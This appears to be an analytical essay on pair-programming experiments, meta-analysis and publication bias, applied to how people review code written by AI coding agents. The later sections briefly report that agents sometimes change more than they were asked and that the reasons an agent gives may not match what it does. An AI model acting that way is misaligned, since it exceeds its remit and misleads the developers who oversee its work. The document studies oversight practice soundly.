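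To make the groups more comparable, the researchers gave everyone the same preliminary task and adjusted for the time it took. Wang and Arisholm describe this pretest as adding a transaction log to a program for a bank's cash machine. In its simplest form the adjustment is:

result = β₀ + β₁ × pretest + β₂ × pair

The variable "pair" is 1 for a pair and 0 for a solo programmer, so β₂ is the difference between a pair and a solo programmer with the same pretest result. The actual models used the logarithms of the times and, for correctness, the logarithm of the odds of success.

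The adjustment removes differences in skill only to the extent that they affect speed on one short task. It does not remove the effect of three more years of Java tools and training, or of working in another country. Country seems to matter. *Effects of Personality on Pair Programming*, a study of 196 professionals from three countries by Hannay, Arisholm and colleagues, found that expertise, task complexity and country predicted pair performance better than personality did, according to *Is AI the better programming partner?* (2023). The researchers translated the materials from Norwegian into Swedish and English while preparing the pair experiment, which suggests that a larger share of the solo programmers were Norwegian.

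The difference in pairing's effect between the two systems is less open to bias than the estimate of its overall effect, because each solo programmer or pair was randomly assigned a version. If the 2004 consultants, who worked in pairs, had simply been better programmers than the 2001 consultants, who worked alone, pairs should have done better on both systems. Instead, their correctness was 48% higher on one and, if anything, lower on the other.

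A change that mattered only for the delegated version could still have produced this pattern. For instance, ordinary Java programmers may have become more familiar with delegated designs between 2001 and 2004. Juniors in the later group would then have had an advantage on the system where pairing appeared to help them, and a pretest on a cash machine might not have revealed it. Only an experiment that assigns people to pairs and solo work at the same time can rule this out.

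Other features of the experiment probably made pairing look less effective than it would be in a settled team. Only ten of the consultants had programmed in pairs before, and one day together may have been too short to get past the inefficient start that pairs had at Utah and in the casino project. Arisholm and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits might be greater if partners worked together for longer and on larger, more complex tasks.

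The consultants presumably first saw the coffee machine's code that day, so the experiment compared easy and difficult work on unfamiliar code. Neither this experiment nor Lui and Chan's compared easy and difficult programs that the programmers already knew well.

*How Pair Programming Influences Team Performance* examines task novelty, using data from 62 development teams at a global software firm. Its results broadly support the idea that pairing gives developers a shared understanding of the work, which makes them readier to step in for each other and so reduces the harm that novel tasks do to a team's performance. This was not an experiment, so teams that paired more may have differed in other ways. The benefit the paper describes also spreads through the team over time, so a one-day comparison of pairs and solo programmers could not capture it.

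### Difficulty and effort in the casino project

Participants in the casino project had more time to settle in. Vanhanen and Lassenius began with five teams of four students, each with one member from every quarter of a ranking by programming skill. Three teams had to pair for all their development work, and members of the other two had to work alone. One of the pairing teams gave up systematic pairing halfway through because its members found it inefficient. The researchers excluded that team from the analysis, which left two teams of each kind.

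The excluded team completed the fewest features of the five, so leaving it out may make pairing look more effective than it was. However, the team's productivity relative to the others did not noticeably change after it stopped pairing regularly, and pairing may not have caused its problems.

Vanhanen and Lassenius expected pairs to compare better with solo programmers on harder features. They asked the solo programmers to rate each feature's complexity from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the ratio of solo teams' effort to pair teams' effort. The correlation was −0.02, so harder features did not favour pairs.

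This result is weak evidence that difficulty makes no difference. The effort ratios for individual features ranged from 0.4 to 5.3, so the solo teams used less than half the pair teams' effort on some features and five times as much on others. With 20 features and that much scatter, a true correlation between about −0.46 and +0.43 would be compatible with the result. Only one of the pair teams got much beyond the tenth feature, so the later ratios depend largely on a single team. The pair teams were also still learning to work together on the first few features, however difficult those features were. A team's productivity was closely related to the experience of its most experienced member, so one strong programmer could have changed the comparison.

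Still, neither this project nor the experiment with the consultants supports the idea that pairs need less extra effort when the work gets harder. The consultants' relative effort rose with complexity, while the students' showed no relation to it. Vanhanen and Lassenius mention research in which people performed worse on complex tasks when others were present, at least when they were strangers. They also suggest that developers who find pairing useful on difficult tasks may be thinking of the quality of the result rather than the hours. That would fit the results for the delegated coffee machine.

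### Relying on a partner in place of testing

The teams in the casino project also reported every defect they found in a feature after its programmers had declared it ready. After delivery, a researcher ran the same set of tests on every system and counted the defects that remained.

| Team | Features | Defects found by the team | Defects found after delivery | Total per feature | Share found before delivery |
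|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1 | 20 | 19 | 6 | 1.25 | 76% |
| Pairs 2 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1.08 | 69% |
| Solo 1 | 25 | 40 | 3 | 1.72 | 93% |
| Solo 2 | 27 | 21 | 1 | 0.81 | 95% |

When the programmers considered their code ready, the pairs' code had 8% fewer defects per feature than the solo programmers' code, averaged over the teams. But the solo teams found nearly all of their defects before delivery, while the pair teams found only about three-quarters of theirs. The pair teams therefore delivered about four times as many defects per feature (0.32 compared with 0.08).

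The 8% difference is too small to rely on, since one of the solo teams had the lowest total. The difference in delivered defects is more consistent, because both pair teams did worse than both solo teams, but it comes from only 14 defects, and the results were not statistically significant. The researcher who ran the final tests knew which teams had paired, although using the same test cases for every team limited the room for bias. Those tests concentrated on basic functions and common errors, so they probably missed other defects in all the systems.

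Vanhanen and Lassenius suspect that the pair teams tested less carefully because they relied on the checking they had already done while programming. The teams spent a similar number of hours on system testing, so the difference would have to be in how well they used those hours. Nobody measured the teams' attitude to testing, so this explanation is a guess. The concern applies beyond this project, though, because any additional check can lead people to relax the others.

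The formula for the value of a review treats L, the loss from a missed defect, as fixed, but later testing helps keep that loss down. In the casino project, the solo teams delivered 4 defects in 52 features. To match that while finding only 74% of their defects before delivery, the pair teams would have had to write code with about 77% fewer defects than the solo teams. A company that adds human review to AI-written code and then tests it less carefully could likewise lose more than it gains.

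Balijepally's experiment with students hints at how such reliance might arise. On the simpler task, the best programmers in the real pairs were more confident in their solutions than those in the nominal pairs, although the real pairs' solutions were no better. On the more complex task, they were no more confident. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a partner is most likely to create unwarranted confidence on easy work, which people are already least inclined to test.

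## What the combined studies show, and how publication bias changes it

Several results in the experiments on difficulty would have changed if two or three people had done better or worse. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average, which depends less on chance than a single result does. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) combined 18 experiments that compared pairs with solo programmers. Most used students, and Vanhanen and Mäntylä note in *A Systematic Mapping Study of Empirical Studies* that only five used professionals. Arisholm, who led the experiment with the coffee machine, co-authored the meta-analysis.

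### Putting different experiments on one scale

The experiments measured quality in different units. Nosek's graders gave marks out of 6, the teaching assistant at Utah counted tests passed, and Arisholm's reviewers judged whether a whole solution was correct. An effect size removes the units by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread within them:

d = (pairs' mean − solos' mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation

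Suppose pairs pass 80% of the tests and solos 75%, and the results within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Then d is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Small samples tend to exaggerate d, so Hedges' g multiplies it by a correction slightly below 1:

g = d × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × (n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs and solo programmers. With ten of each, the correction is 0.96 and g is 0.32. In the results below, a positive g favours the pairs, meaning better quality, a shorter duration or less effort. A negative g for effort means that pairs used more person-hours.

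On the common scale, a gap of five points gives a large g if everyone's scores are close together and a small g if they vary widely. Two experiments with the same g may therefore differ a good deal in how many faults the second programmer prevented.

### Fixed and random effects

A meta-analysis gives more weight to precise results. When g is small, its sampling variance is roughly 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. This is 0.4 for Nosek's experiment, which had five pairs and five solo programmers, and about 0.02 for the experiment with consultants, which had 98 pairs and 99 solo programmers.

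A fixed-effects average weights each experiment by 1 divided by this variance, so the larger of those two experiments counts about 20 times as much as the smaller. The method assumes that every experiment estimates the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance.

A random-effects average allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to the next. It adds the variance between experiments, written τ², to each experiment's own variance v:

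weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

If τ² were 0.1, the two variances would become 0.5 and 0.12, and the larger experiment would get only about four times the weight of the smaller. The weights become more equal as the true effects differ more between experiments.

Hannay and colleagues found significant heterogeneity: the results varied more than chance would explain. This favours the random-effects average, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. Pairing is unlikely to have had the same effect on students who worked at home for six weeks as on consultants who spent one day on a coffee-machine task. But that average reflects the mix of people and tasks that researchers happened to study, and the effect for a particular team may be far from it.

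### Better quality, shorter duration, more effort

For quality, the random-effects average was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.60. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, g converts into the chance that a randomly chosen pair does better than a randomly chosen solo programmer:

chance = Φ(g ÷ √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A g of zero gives 50%.

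| Outcome | Random-effects g | Chance that a random pair does better |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.33 | 59% |
| Duration | 0.54 | 65% |
| Effort | −0.52 | 36% |

The interval for quality runs from 52% to 66%, so even before correcting for publication bias, a solo programmer would match or beat a pair about four times in ten.

The effort result is not statistically significant under random effects, although the paper's abstract calls it significant. Nearly every experiment described so far found that pairs used more person-hours, so the result should not be read as showing that pairs require no extra effort. The uncertainty is wide because the size of the increase varied between experiments.

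A pair's effort is twice its duration, so the last two rows largely describe the same hours. By a rough calculation, they would fit a pair that takes about 28% less time than a solo programmer and uses about 43% more person-hours, close to Nosek's 42%. This assumes that both averages came from the same experiments and that pairs' and solo programmers' times had the same spread.

### Looking for the missing studies

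Publication bias can inflate an average even if every published experiment is sound. With five pairs and five solo programmers, g has to exceed about 1.3 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.33 and journals accept only significant results, the small experiments that get published will overestimate it about fourfold. An experiment the size of Arisholm's needs a g of only about 0.28, so it can be published without overestimating the effect.

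Researchers usually look for publication bias with a funnel plot. Each study is a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, so large studies sit at the top and small ones at the bottom. Results vary more among small studies, so without bias the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results were not published, the bottom corner where they would have appeared is empty.

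The fixed-effects average for quality was 0.23, and the random-effects average was 0.33. The random-effects method gives small experiments more weight, so its higher average suggests that small experiments reported larger benefits than large ones.

Trim and fill, which Duval and Tweedie published in 2000, estimates how many studies are missing and what the average would be with them included. The analyst calculates the average and ranks the n studies by their distance from it, whichever side they are on. If nothing is missing, the high ranks should fall about equally on both sides. With T as the sum of the ranks of the studies above the average, one common estimate is:

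number missing = (4T − n(n + 1)) ÷ (2n − 1)

The analyst trims that many studies from the high end, recalculates the average without them, re-ranks all the studies around the new average, and repeats this until the number stops changing. She then restores the trimmed studies and adds a mirror image of each on the low side.

In an invented example with seven studies, four large ones have effects of −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and three small ones have effects of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each large study has five times the weight of a small one, so the average is 0.15. The four studies above the average have ranks 2, 5, 6 and 7, which add up to a T of 20, and the formula gives 24 ÷ 13, or about two missing studies. Without the two highest results, the average falls to 0.08. A second round again gives two missing studies, and adding the mirror images leaves the corrected average at 0.08.

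If the analyst instead uses random effects and finds so much heterogeneity that all seven studies count almost equally, the average starts at 0.37, much closer to the small studies. Only three studies lie above it, with ranks 2, 5 and 7, so T is 14 and the formula gives exactly zero. The same seven results can therefore produce an estimate of two missing studies or none, depending on where the analyst places the centre.

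Hannay and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data. Trim and fill added six missing studies of software quality when they centred it on the fixed-effects estimate, but none when they centred it on the random-effects estimate.

| Average for quality | As published | With six studies added | Chance that a random pair does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | 0.23 | 0.03 | 56%, falling to 51% |
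| Random effects | 0.33 | 0.07 | 59%, falling to 52% |

Six unseen experiments are enough to remove most of the benefit to quality. Whether they exist is another matter.

### Other reasons for a lopsided funnel

Small experiments may show larger benefits because their participants or tasks differ from those in large ones. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and student experiments are often small, while the large experiment with consultants included many senior programmers. If pairing helps novices more than experts, as the results for junior consultants suggest, the small experiments would show larger benefits even if every experiment had been published. Participants' enthusiasm for pairing, as at Utah, could have a similar effect.

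Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns in its handbook against equating an asymmetrical funnel plot with publication bias. Current medical reviews follow this advice. *Efficacy of Ultrasound-Guided Pectointercostal Fascial Block Versus Control and Alternative Regional Techniques*, from September 2026, lists true differences between studies, differences in method between small and large trials, and chance as other possible causes of asymmetry. It reports trim and fill under both fixed and random effects because the choice of model affects how many studies are added, and it does not treat the corrected average as an unbiased estimate.

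Simulations, in which researchers create artificial studies with a known true effect and check whether a method recovers it, give further reason for caution about trim and fill. *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) reports that the method gave biased averages when the true effect varied between studies, and that the bias grew as the variation increased. The corrected average could be too high or too low, depending on how the artificial data were generated. The main simulations used 50 studies each, and the method did slightly worse with ten. The pair-programming evidence, with 18 experiments and strong variation between them, is the kind of case in which trim and fill performs poorly.

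Trim and fill can also miss publication bias. *A regression-based method for detecting publication bias in multivariate meta-analysis* (2020) evaluates it as a test for bias in another set of simulations. When heterogeneity was large, the test produced fewer false positives than its nominal error rate implies and became less able to detect real bias. The paper suggests that outliers, which heterogeneity makes more common, interfere with the method.

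The random-effects version added no studies, which is therefore weak evidence that none are missing. The six that the fixed-effects version added may equally result from the mix of students and professionals. The corrected figure of 0.07 shows how fragile the benefit is, but there is no good reason to prefer it as an estimate of the true effect.

Nobody seems to have reanalysed the 18 experiments with a newer correction for publication bias, and it is not obvious which correction would be best. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) note that statisticians often test a new method on artificial data they designed themselves, so they can favour it. These tests also use different data and compare different methods, and their recommendations conflict. Bartoš and colleagues propose shared tests, kept separate from the development of new methods, and have built a prototype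 for publication-bias corrections. They expect such tests to rule out clearly poor methods but not to identify a single best one.

### What a smaller benefit does to the value of a second programmer

A g cannot go straight into the formula q × p × L − c. A standard conversion, which assumes that the underlying scores follow a logistic distribution, turns it into a change in the odds of a correct result:

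odds ratio = e^(1.81 × g)

Suppose 60% of solo programs are correct, so q is 0.4 and the odds of success are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. A g of 0.33 multiplies those odds by 1.82, to 2.73, so 73% of the pairs' programs are correct. Pairing therefore prevents 13 of every 40 faulty programs, and p is 0.33. With a g of 0.07, only 63% of the pairs' programs are correct, and p is 0.08.

The remaining figures come from earlier examples, in which a missed defect adds 20 hours of work and a pair spends two more person-hours than a solo programmer on a ten-hour task.

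| g for quality | Pairs' programs correct | p | Loss prevented (hours) | Extra effort (hours) | Value of pairing (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 73% | 0.33 | 2.6 | 2 | +0.6 |
| 0.07 | 63% | 0.08 | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 |

Pairing breaks even at a g of about 0.24, which lies between the published estimate and the corrected one. A team that doesn't know how much publication bias there is therefore can't tell whether pairing would save time overall on such a task. If a missed defect wasted 100 hours instead of 20, pairing would prevent an expected loss of three hours even at a g of 0.07, which is still more than the extra time it takes.

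Publication bias may also have affected the time estimates. Researchers or journals that preferred results favourable to pairing would have tended not to publish experiments in which pairs were slow. If so, the true extra effort is greater than the published average, and c should be higher than the value in the table.

### The claim about difficulty is almost untested

If the six missing experiments exist, the claim that a second programmer reduces defects on average becomes weaker. A second programmer could still help more on difficult work, even with a lower average. Suppose pairing slightly lowered quality on easy tasks (g = −0.2) and raised it on hard ones (g = 0.34). If half the experiments used each kind of task, the average would be 0.07. The consultants' results had roughly this pattern.

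Publication bias could have hidden evidence for the claim. If pairing has no effect on quality on easy tasks, experiments with easy tasks would usually produce null results, which are the most likely to go unpublished. The published studies would then mainly cover tasks on which pairing helps, and the benefit would look more general than it is.

But evidence that might be missing can't be counted as support. Only two of the 18 experiments, one of them Arisholm's, examined task difficulty, and their results conflicted. Hannay and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a closer look at the evidence that pairs are faster on simple tasks and produce better code on complex ones. This conclusion closely resembles Arisholm's result with consultants and shares that experiment's weaknesses, including the three-year gap between testing the solo programmers and testing the pairs. A reader could easily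 mistake it for a finding about all 18 experiments.

Trim and fill doesn't help here, because two results are too few to judge whether a funnel plot is asymmetric. Selective reporting can be a greater problem for findings about subgroups than for averages. Suppose an experiment measures quality, duration and effort, and records four characteristics that might change the effect of pairing, such as difficulty and experience. The researchers can test each characteristic against each outcome, for a total of 12 tests. If none of the characteristics matters and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the paper reports only one significant result, readers can't tell that the researchers ran 11 other tests.

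Researchers also need about four times as many participants to measure how the effect differs between easy and hard tasks as precisely as they could measure the average effect. If they split a sample into equal halves, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, so the difference between the halves has four times the variance. Most pair-programming experiments were already too small to measure the average effect precisely.

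Arisholm's experiment deserves more trust than a subgroup finding made afterwards because its design included difficulty from the start, so the pattern is unlikely to have come from searching through the data. The result still needs a replication, which the second experiment in the meta-analysis did not provide.

### Later reviews

Most later reviews concern education. According to Vanhanen and Mäntylä, Salleh and colleagues (2011) reviewed 73 papers on pairing in university computing courses, looking at its effectiveness and how well partners suited each other. In *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses*, Umapathy and Ritzhaupt (2017) combined 18 manuscripts covering 3,308 students. They found benefits for programming assignments, exams and passing rates, but not for measures of students' feelings and attitudes.

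Umapathy and Ritzhaupt (2017) presented an earlier version of the same analysis at a conference in March 2017, five months before the journal article, and reported benefits in all four areas. The journal version was less favourable about attitudes, although it drew on the same body of research, with the same number of manuscripts and students. The conference version used 49 separate effect sizes, while the journal version used 28 independent ones. Effect sizes from the same students partly repeat each other, so counting them as separate evidence makes an average look more certain than it is.

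A large randomised trial is a useful check on averages that publication bias may have inflated, because it is less likely than a small experiment to find a large effect by chance. Bowman, Jarratt and colleagues (2020), in *Pair Programming in Perspective*, ran one with 1,530 undergraduates, almost half as many as in all of Umapathy and Ritzhaupt's sources combined. Over four semesters, they assigned 96 lab sections of three introductory courses to either pair programming or individual work.

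In the full sample, pairing was unrelated to virtually all the outcomes. White students who paired got lower grades and were less likely to continue with computer science, mainly when their partner had either little or a lot of programming experience. Bowman and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier research partly to the small samples and missing control variables in that research. They also infer from the signs of publication bias found by Hannay and colleagues that null and negative results have probably been underreported.

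Their trial fits that reading, but it measured students' achievement and whether they stayed in the subject, not faults in their programs. A student can hand in better code with a partner's help and still learn no more than she would have alone, so the null result is only indirect evidence about defects.

Vanhanen and Mäntylä found 154 papers with evidence on pair programming in industry, almost all of which the earlier systematic reviews had left out. Their paper is a mapping study, which classifies research by topic and method without combining the results. Productivity and quality were among the most thoroughly studied topics. Many other topics had little comparative data, and often only descriptions of what a team had done.

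Vanhanen and Mäntylä list the "targets" of pairing, meaning the work that people choose to do in pairs, as one of the four topics where further research would be most valuable. A team faces the same question when it decides which tasks deserve a second person. The larger number of industrial papers would not necessarily remove publication bias. Some are experience reports, in which people describe their own projects without any scientific method of collecting data, and a company that abandoned pairing after a month has less reason to write one.

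### A similar asymmetry in research on AI assistants

Research on AI coding tools shows a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 effect sizes from 14 productivity studies. The studies compared programming with and without an AI assistant, measuring time taken, changes committed or lines of code written. None of them measured defects, so the results concern effort saved, not whether a human reviewer finds faults in AI-written code.

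The average effect was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. This is almost identical to the figure for the quality of pairs' work, but it measures something else. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 99%. The estimated τ² of 0.22 implies that true effects in comparable settings could range from about −0.6 to 1.3, so an assistant could make some developers much slower and others much faster.

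Maier and colleagues checked for bias with Egger's test, which looks at whether less precise studies report systematically different effects, and found strong asymmetry (p < 0.001). Trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds them, added none. They take this to mean that the asymmetry does not reflect systematic suppression of null results and may come from true differences between the studies. For learning, where the average effect of 0.14 was not significant, neither method showed signs of bias.

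The conclusion about productivity is more reassuring than the evidence justifies. Maier and colleagues used a random-effects model, under which trim and fill is unlikely to detect missing studies when heterogeneity is 99%. In Hannay and colleagues' data, trim and fill also added no studies under a random-effects model, but it added six under a fixed-effects model.

Real differences between the studies are still a plausible explanation. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero. Setting accounted for about 36% of the heterogeneity. Laboratory tasks are short and require little knowledge of an existing code base, so an assistant may really save more time there.

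However, the setting is hard to separate from other features of the studies. In Maier and colleagues' list, all six peer-reviewed studies were laboratory experiments, while all seven studies from companies and open-source projects were preprints. Maier and colleagues also rated every laboratory experiment as having a high risk of bias. Across all settings, the average effect was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in those with a higher risk, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Someone who read only the peer-reviewed studies would therefore miss all the studies from real projects, which found the smallest gains.

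The studies appeared between 2022 and 2025, and many tested early versions of GitHub Copilot, which mostly suggested code as the developer typed. Their average is therefore a poor guide to how much time the coding agents of late 2026 save. Publication status, setting and risk of bias will probably continue to overlap in future studies, because short laboratory experiments will remain easier to run and publish than studies of whole companies.

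## Pairing compared with review by a separate person

Most of the experiments so far compared pairs with programmers whose work nobody else checked. People who oversee AI-written code usually read a change after an agent has finished it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, and the developers talked about this kind of review more than any other form of oversight. The evidence on pairing applies to this kind of review only if a later reviewer contributes much the same thing as a partner.

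Müller compared the two directly at the University of Karlsruhe, with 20 computer science students in 2002 and 18 in 2003.

### Two programs, two methods

Each student worked on one program with a partner and on the other by the review method. One task was to find the zeros of a cubic polynomial, which required careful handling of rounding and special cases. The other was to solve a shuffle puzzle within a given number of moves and list the moves. This required backtracking, which means trying moves and undoing those that don't lead to a solution. The students knew this method from their first courses.

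The counterbalanced design used four groups to cover every combination of method and task order, so that neither an easier task nor practice could consistently favour one method. This precaution was sensible because average effort fell from 580 person-minutes on the first task to 470 on the second.

In the review method, a student wrote code alone, compiling but not running it, until she thought it was finished. Another student then checked a printout for errors using a checklist, and neither knew who the other was. Müller told the reviewers to ignore design flaws, breaches of convention and ideas for a better solution. The first student got the program back with short descriptions of the errors, and only then began to run and test it. Pairs could run their programs from the start.

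The ban on running code followed an argument by Humphrey, who wrote about personal discipline in programming. He said that reviewers take code more seriously if they know nobody has run it, and that authors write more carefully if they don't want a reviewer to find mistakes.

In Müller's 2002 experiment, both partners wrote their own solution and then reviewed each other's. Three students admitted they had picked up ideas from the program they reviewed, so Müller dropped their results. In the 2003 experiment, one partner wrote the program and the other only reviewed it. The two experiments produced 19 programs written by pairs and 23 written solo and then reviewed.

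### Equal correctness at about equal cost

To keep the comparison of effort fair, Müller added a final phase in which every program had to pass at least 95 of 100 acceptance tests. Students whose program passed fewer saw the output of the failed tests, fixed the program and tried again. Müller then ran a much larger test, with 700,000 cases for the polynomial and 15,000 for the puzzle, on the versions from before and after this phase.

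The table gives the pairs' figure first and the reviewed solo programmers' second. Effort is in person-minutes and includes the reviewer's time.

| Task | Correctness before final phase | Effort before final phase | Final correctness | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 49.4% v. 48.7% | 435 v. 362 | 93.3% v. 96.5% | 521 v. 428 |
| Puzzle | 59.6% v. 36.1% | 444 v. 419 | 99.7% v. 98.3% | 570 v. 603 |
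| Both | 54.8% v. 42.4% | 440 v. 389 | 96.7% v. 97.3% | 547 v. 512 |

The pairs had spent 13% more effort than the reviewed solo programmers when they first thought they were done, and their programs were more correct. Once every program met the standard, the difference in effort was 7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Müller concludes that pairs and reviewed solo programmers cost about the same if their programs have to be similarly correct.

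The results are too imprecise to establish that pairing and review take equal effort. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from pairs needing 20% less effort to pairs needing 34% more. In *Should we use Programmer Pairs or Single Developers for the next Project?*, Müller estimates that it would take 1,936 developers to detect a difference as small as the one he observed, though he remains convinced that there is a difference. The estimated difference in effort is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Pairs needed 5% more effort in the first analysis of the 2002 data, but only 1% more without the three students who had picked up ideas.

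The pairs' early lead in correctness came almost entirely from the puzzle task, where they also used 6% less total effort. On the polynomial task they used 22% more effort and had no such lead. Each of these figures comes from only 9 to 12 programs, so the difference between the tasks may be due to chance.

Pairing and solo work with review took similar total effort, but pairs finished much sooner. An average pair finished in about 273 minutes. A solo programmer and a reviewer, working one after the other, needed 512 minutes, plus any time the program waited for a reviewer, which Müller did not count.

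### What the reviews contributed

Müller measured correctness and cost, which do not show what share of defects the reviewers found. He also had no group of solo programmers working without review, so the results do not show how much review helped. Müller (2004), in *Are Reviews an Alternative to Pair Programming?*, reports that students in the first experiment got little feedback from their reviewers. He suspects that they wrote better programs because they knew someone would read them. One student said he had tried to make his program easier to understand for this reason.

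If that is right, part of a review's value comes before the reviewer reads any code. This early effect lowers q, the chance of a defect, in the formula q × p × L − c, but doesn't change p, the reviewer's chance of finding it. The students worried that someone would blame them for a bad program. These experiments provide no evidence that a coding agent writes better code because a person will read it.

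The participants may also have favoured pairing. They had signed up for a course on extreme programming, a development method that includes pairing, and only one of them rated review as the more effective technique. Few had much experience of either pairing or review.

### Pairs against formal inspection

The Karlsruhe reviews were informal, unlike a Fagan inspection, in which several people prepare separately and then go through the work in a structured meeting. In *An empirical comparison between pair development and software inspection in Thailand*, Phongpaibul and Boehm (2006) compared Fagan inspection with development in pairs. In a classroom experiment, pairs used 24% less effort than the inspection group and produced better software. In an industry experiment, pairs used about 4% more effort, and their software had about 40% fewer major defects.

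If a project with inspections took 100 hours and left ten major defects, the same project with pairs would take about 104 hours and leave about six. Pairing would be worth the extra time if each major defect took more than an hour to fix.

Phongpaibul and Boehm (2007), in *A Replicate Empirical Comparison between Pair Development and Software Development with Inspection*, report that pairs achieved equal or better quality with less effort in both of their Thai classroom experiments. They repeated the comparison with graduate students at the University of Southern California to see whether culture affected the results, but most of those students came from India, whose culture they considered too similar to Thailand's for a useful test. Phongpaibul (2007), in *Experimental and analytical comparison between pair development and software development*, covers four classroom experiments but only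 one in industry, so the 40% reduction still needs replication.

These results favour pairing more than the Karlsruhe ones do, perhaps partly because inspections take more staff time. A reviewer in Karlsruhe spent about an hour on a program, while an inspection occupies several people. A team that asks one colleague to read a pull request is closer to the Karlsruhe setup. But staff time cannot explain why the pairs' code had fewer defects in the industry experiment, which suggests that a partner can prevent faults that even a formal check misses.

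### What a partner has and a later reviewer lacks

A partner hears why the driver chose one approach over another, while a later reviewer has to work this out from the code unless the author wrote it down. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. In Karlsruhe, one author could not understand his reviewer's comments and could not ask about them because the review was anonymous.

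Code from an agent causes the same difficulty. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that changing a font size had taken quite a while because someone else, in this case an agent, had written the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when people had to extend the program without the agent.

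A partner can also object to a design before anyone has built on it. A reviewer who objects later is asking for a rewrite, and may accept a mediocre design instead. Müller's reviewers could not object to the design at all. Several of the earlier studies suggest that pairs gain mainly from working out a design together. If so, his experiments excluded reviewers from the work where a second person helps most.

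Partners share responsibility for the result. In Karlsruhe, both had to agree before they asked for another acceptance test, while a solo programmer could ask on impulse. Solo programmers used 4.9 tests on average and pairs used 3.3, but the median was 3 in both groups, so a few impatient people account for the gap. Shared responsibility may also make people complacent, as Vanhanen and Lassenius suspected it did in the casino project's pairs.

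### What a separate reviewer gains

A reviewer who took no part in the work is independent of the author's assumptions. If two partners misread a requirement at the start, both will check the code against the same misreading. Someone who reads the requirement afresh has a better chance of noticing the error.

The benefit of a reviewer's independence depends on what kinds of faults a program has. Suppose a partner catches 70% of slips, such as a wrong variable, but only 10% of faults that come from a shared misunderstanding, and a separate reviewer catches 40% of each. The reviewer then finds more faults than the partner only if misunderstandings cause more than half of them. The Karlsruhe tasks were unlikely to show a benefit from independence, because requirements such as finding the zeros of a polynomial are hard to misunderstand.

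When an AI agent writes the code, the independence of the review depends on who does it. A developer who misreads a requirement and gives the agent the wrong instructions is likely to approve code that follows them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and only 21% said they relied on another developer to check agent-written code. The usual reviewer may therefore lack both an outsider's independence and the view of the reasoning that a pair-programming partner has.

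### Following an agent's steps or reading the result

Like the navigator in a pair, a developer who follows an agent's steps sees the work develop and can stop it early. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were much like the objections a navigator would raise. The agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%).

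An agent can write faster than a person can read, and the reasons it gives may not match what it does. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely monitored agents as they worked. Some found that correcting an agent partway through did not work, so they stopped it and started again with a new prompt. Many focused on agreeing a plan with the agent beforehand, which lets a developer influence the design as a pair-programming partner would, without watching the agent for hours.

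Being present while an agent works doesn't guarantee close attention either. Agents often ask permission before they run a command or open a file, and 64% of Wu and colleagues' respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code.

A developer who reads only the finished change is closer to a Karlsruhe reviewer, although she can comment on the design and ask for an explanation. She may also receive code that has already passed its tests, which Humphrey wanted to avoid. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

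In practice, people move between the roles of partner and reviewer. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes supervision as a loop in which developers plan, monitor, review and correct, then return to monitoring. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that a substantial share of what people write on AI-generated pull requests steers the agent rather than evaluating the code. Many of these pull requests get no recorded review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's approval is enough for most changes, which would leave people with neither role unless the agent's reasoning is uncertain or the stakes are high.

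### From 124 lines to 10,000

The finding that pairing and separate review take similar person-time does not carry over to AI-written code, because most of the time in the Karlsruhe study went into writing. Review took 63 of the 512 person-minutes that a solo programmer and a reviewer spent, and an AI author removes much of the other 449. A person can then either watch the agent, which takes as long as the agent runs, or read the result, which takes longer the more code there is, and these two times need not be equal.

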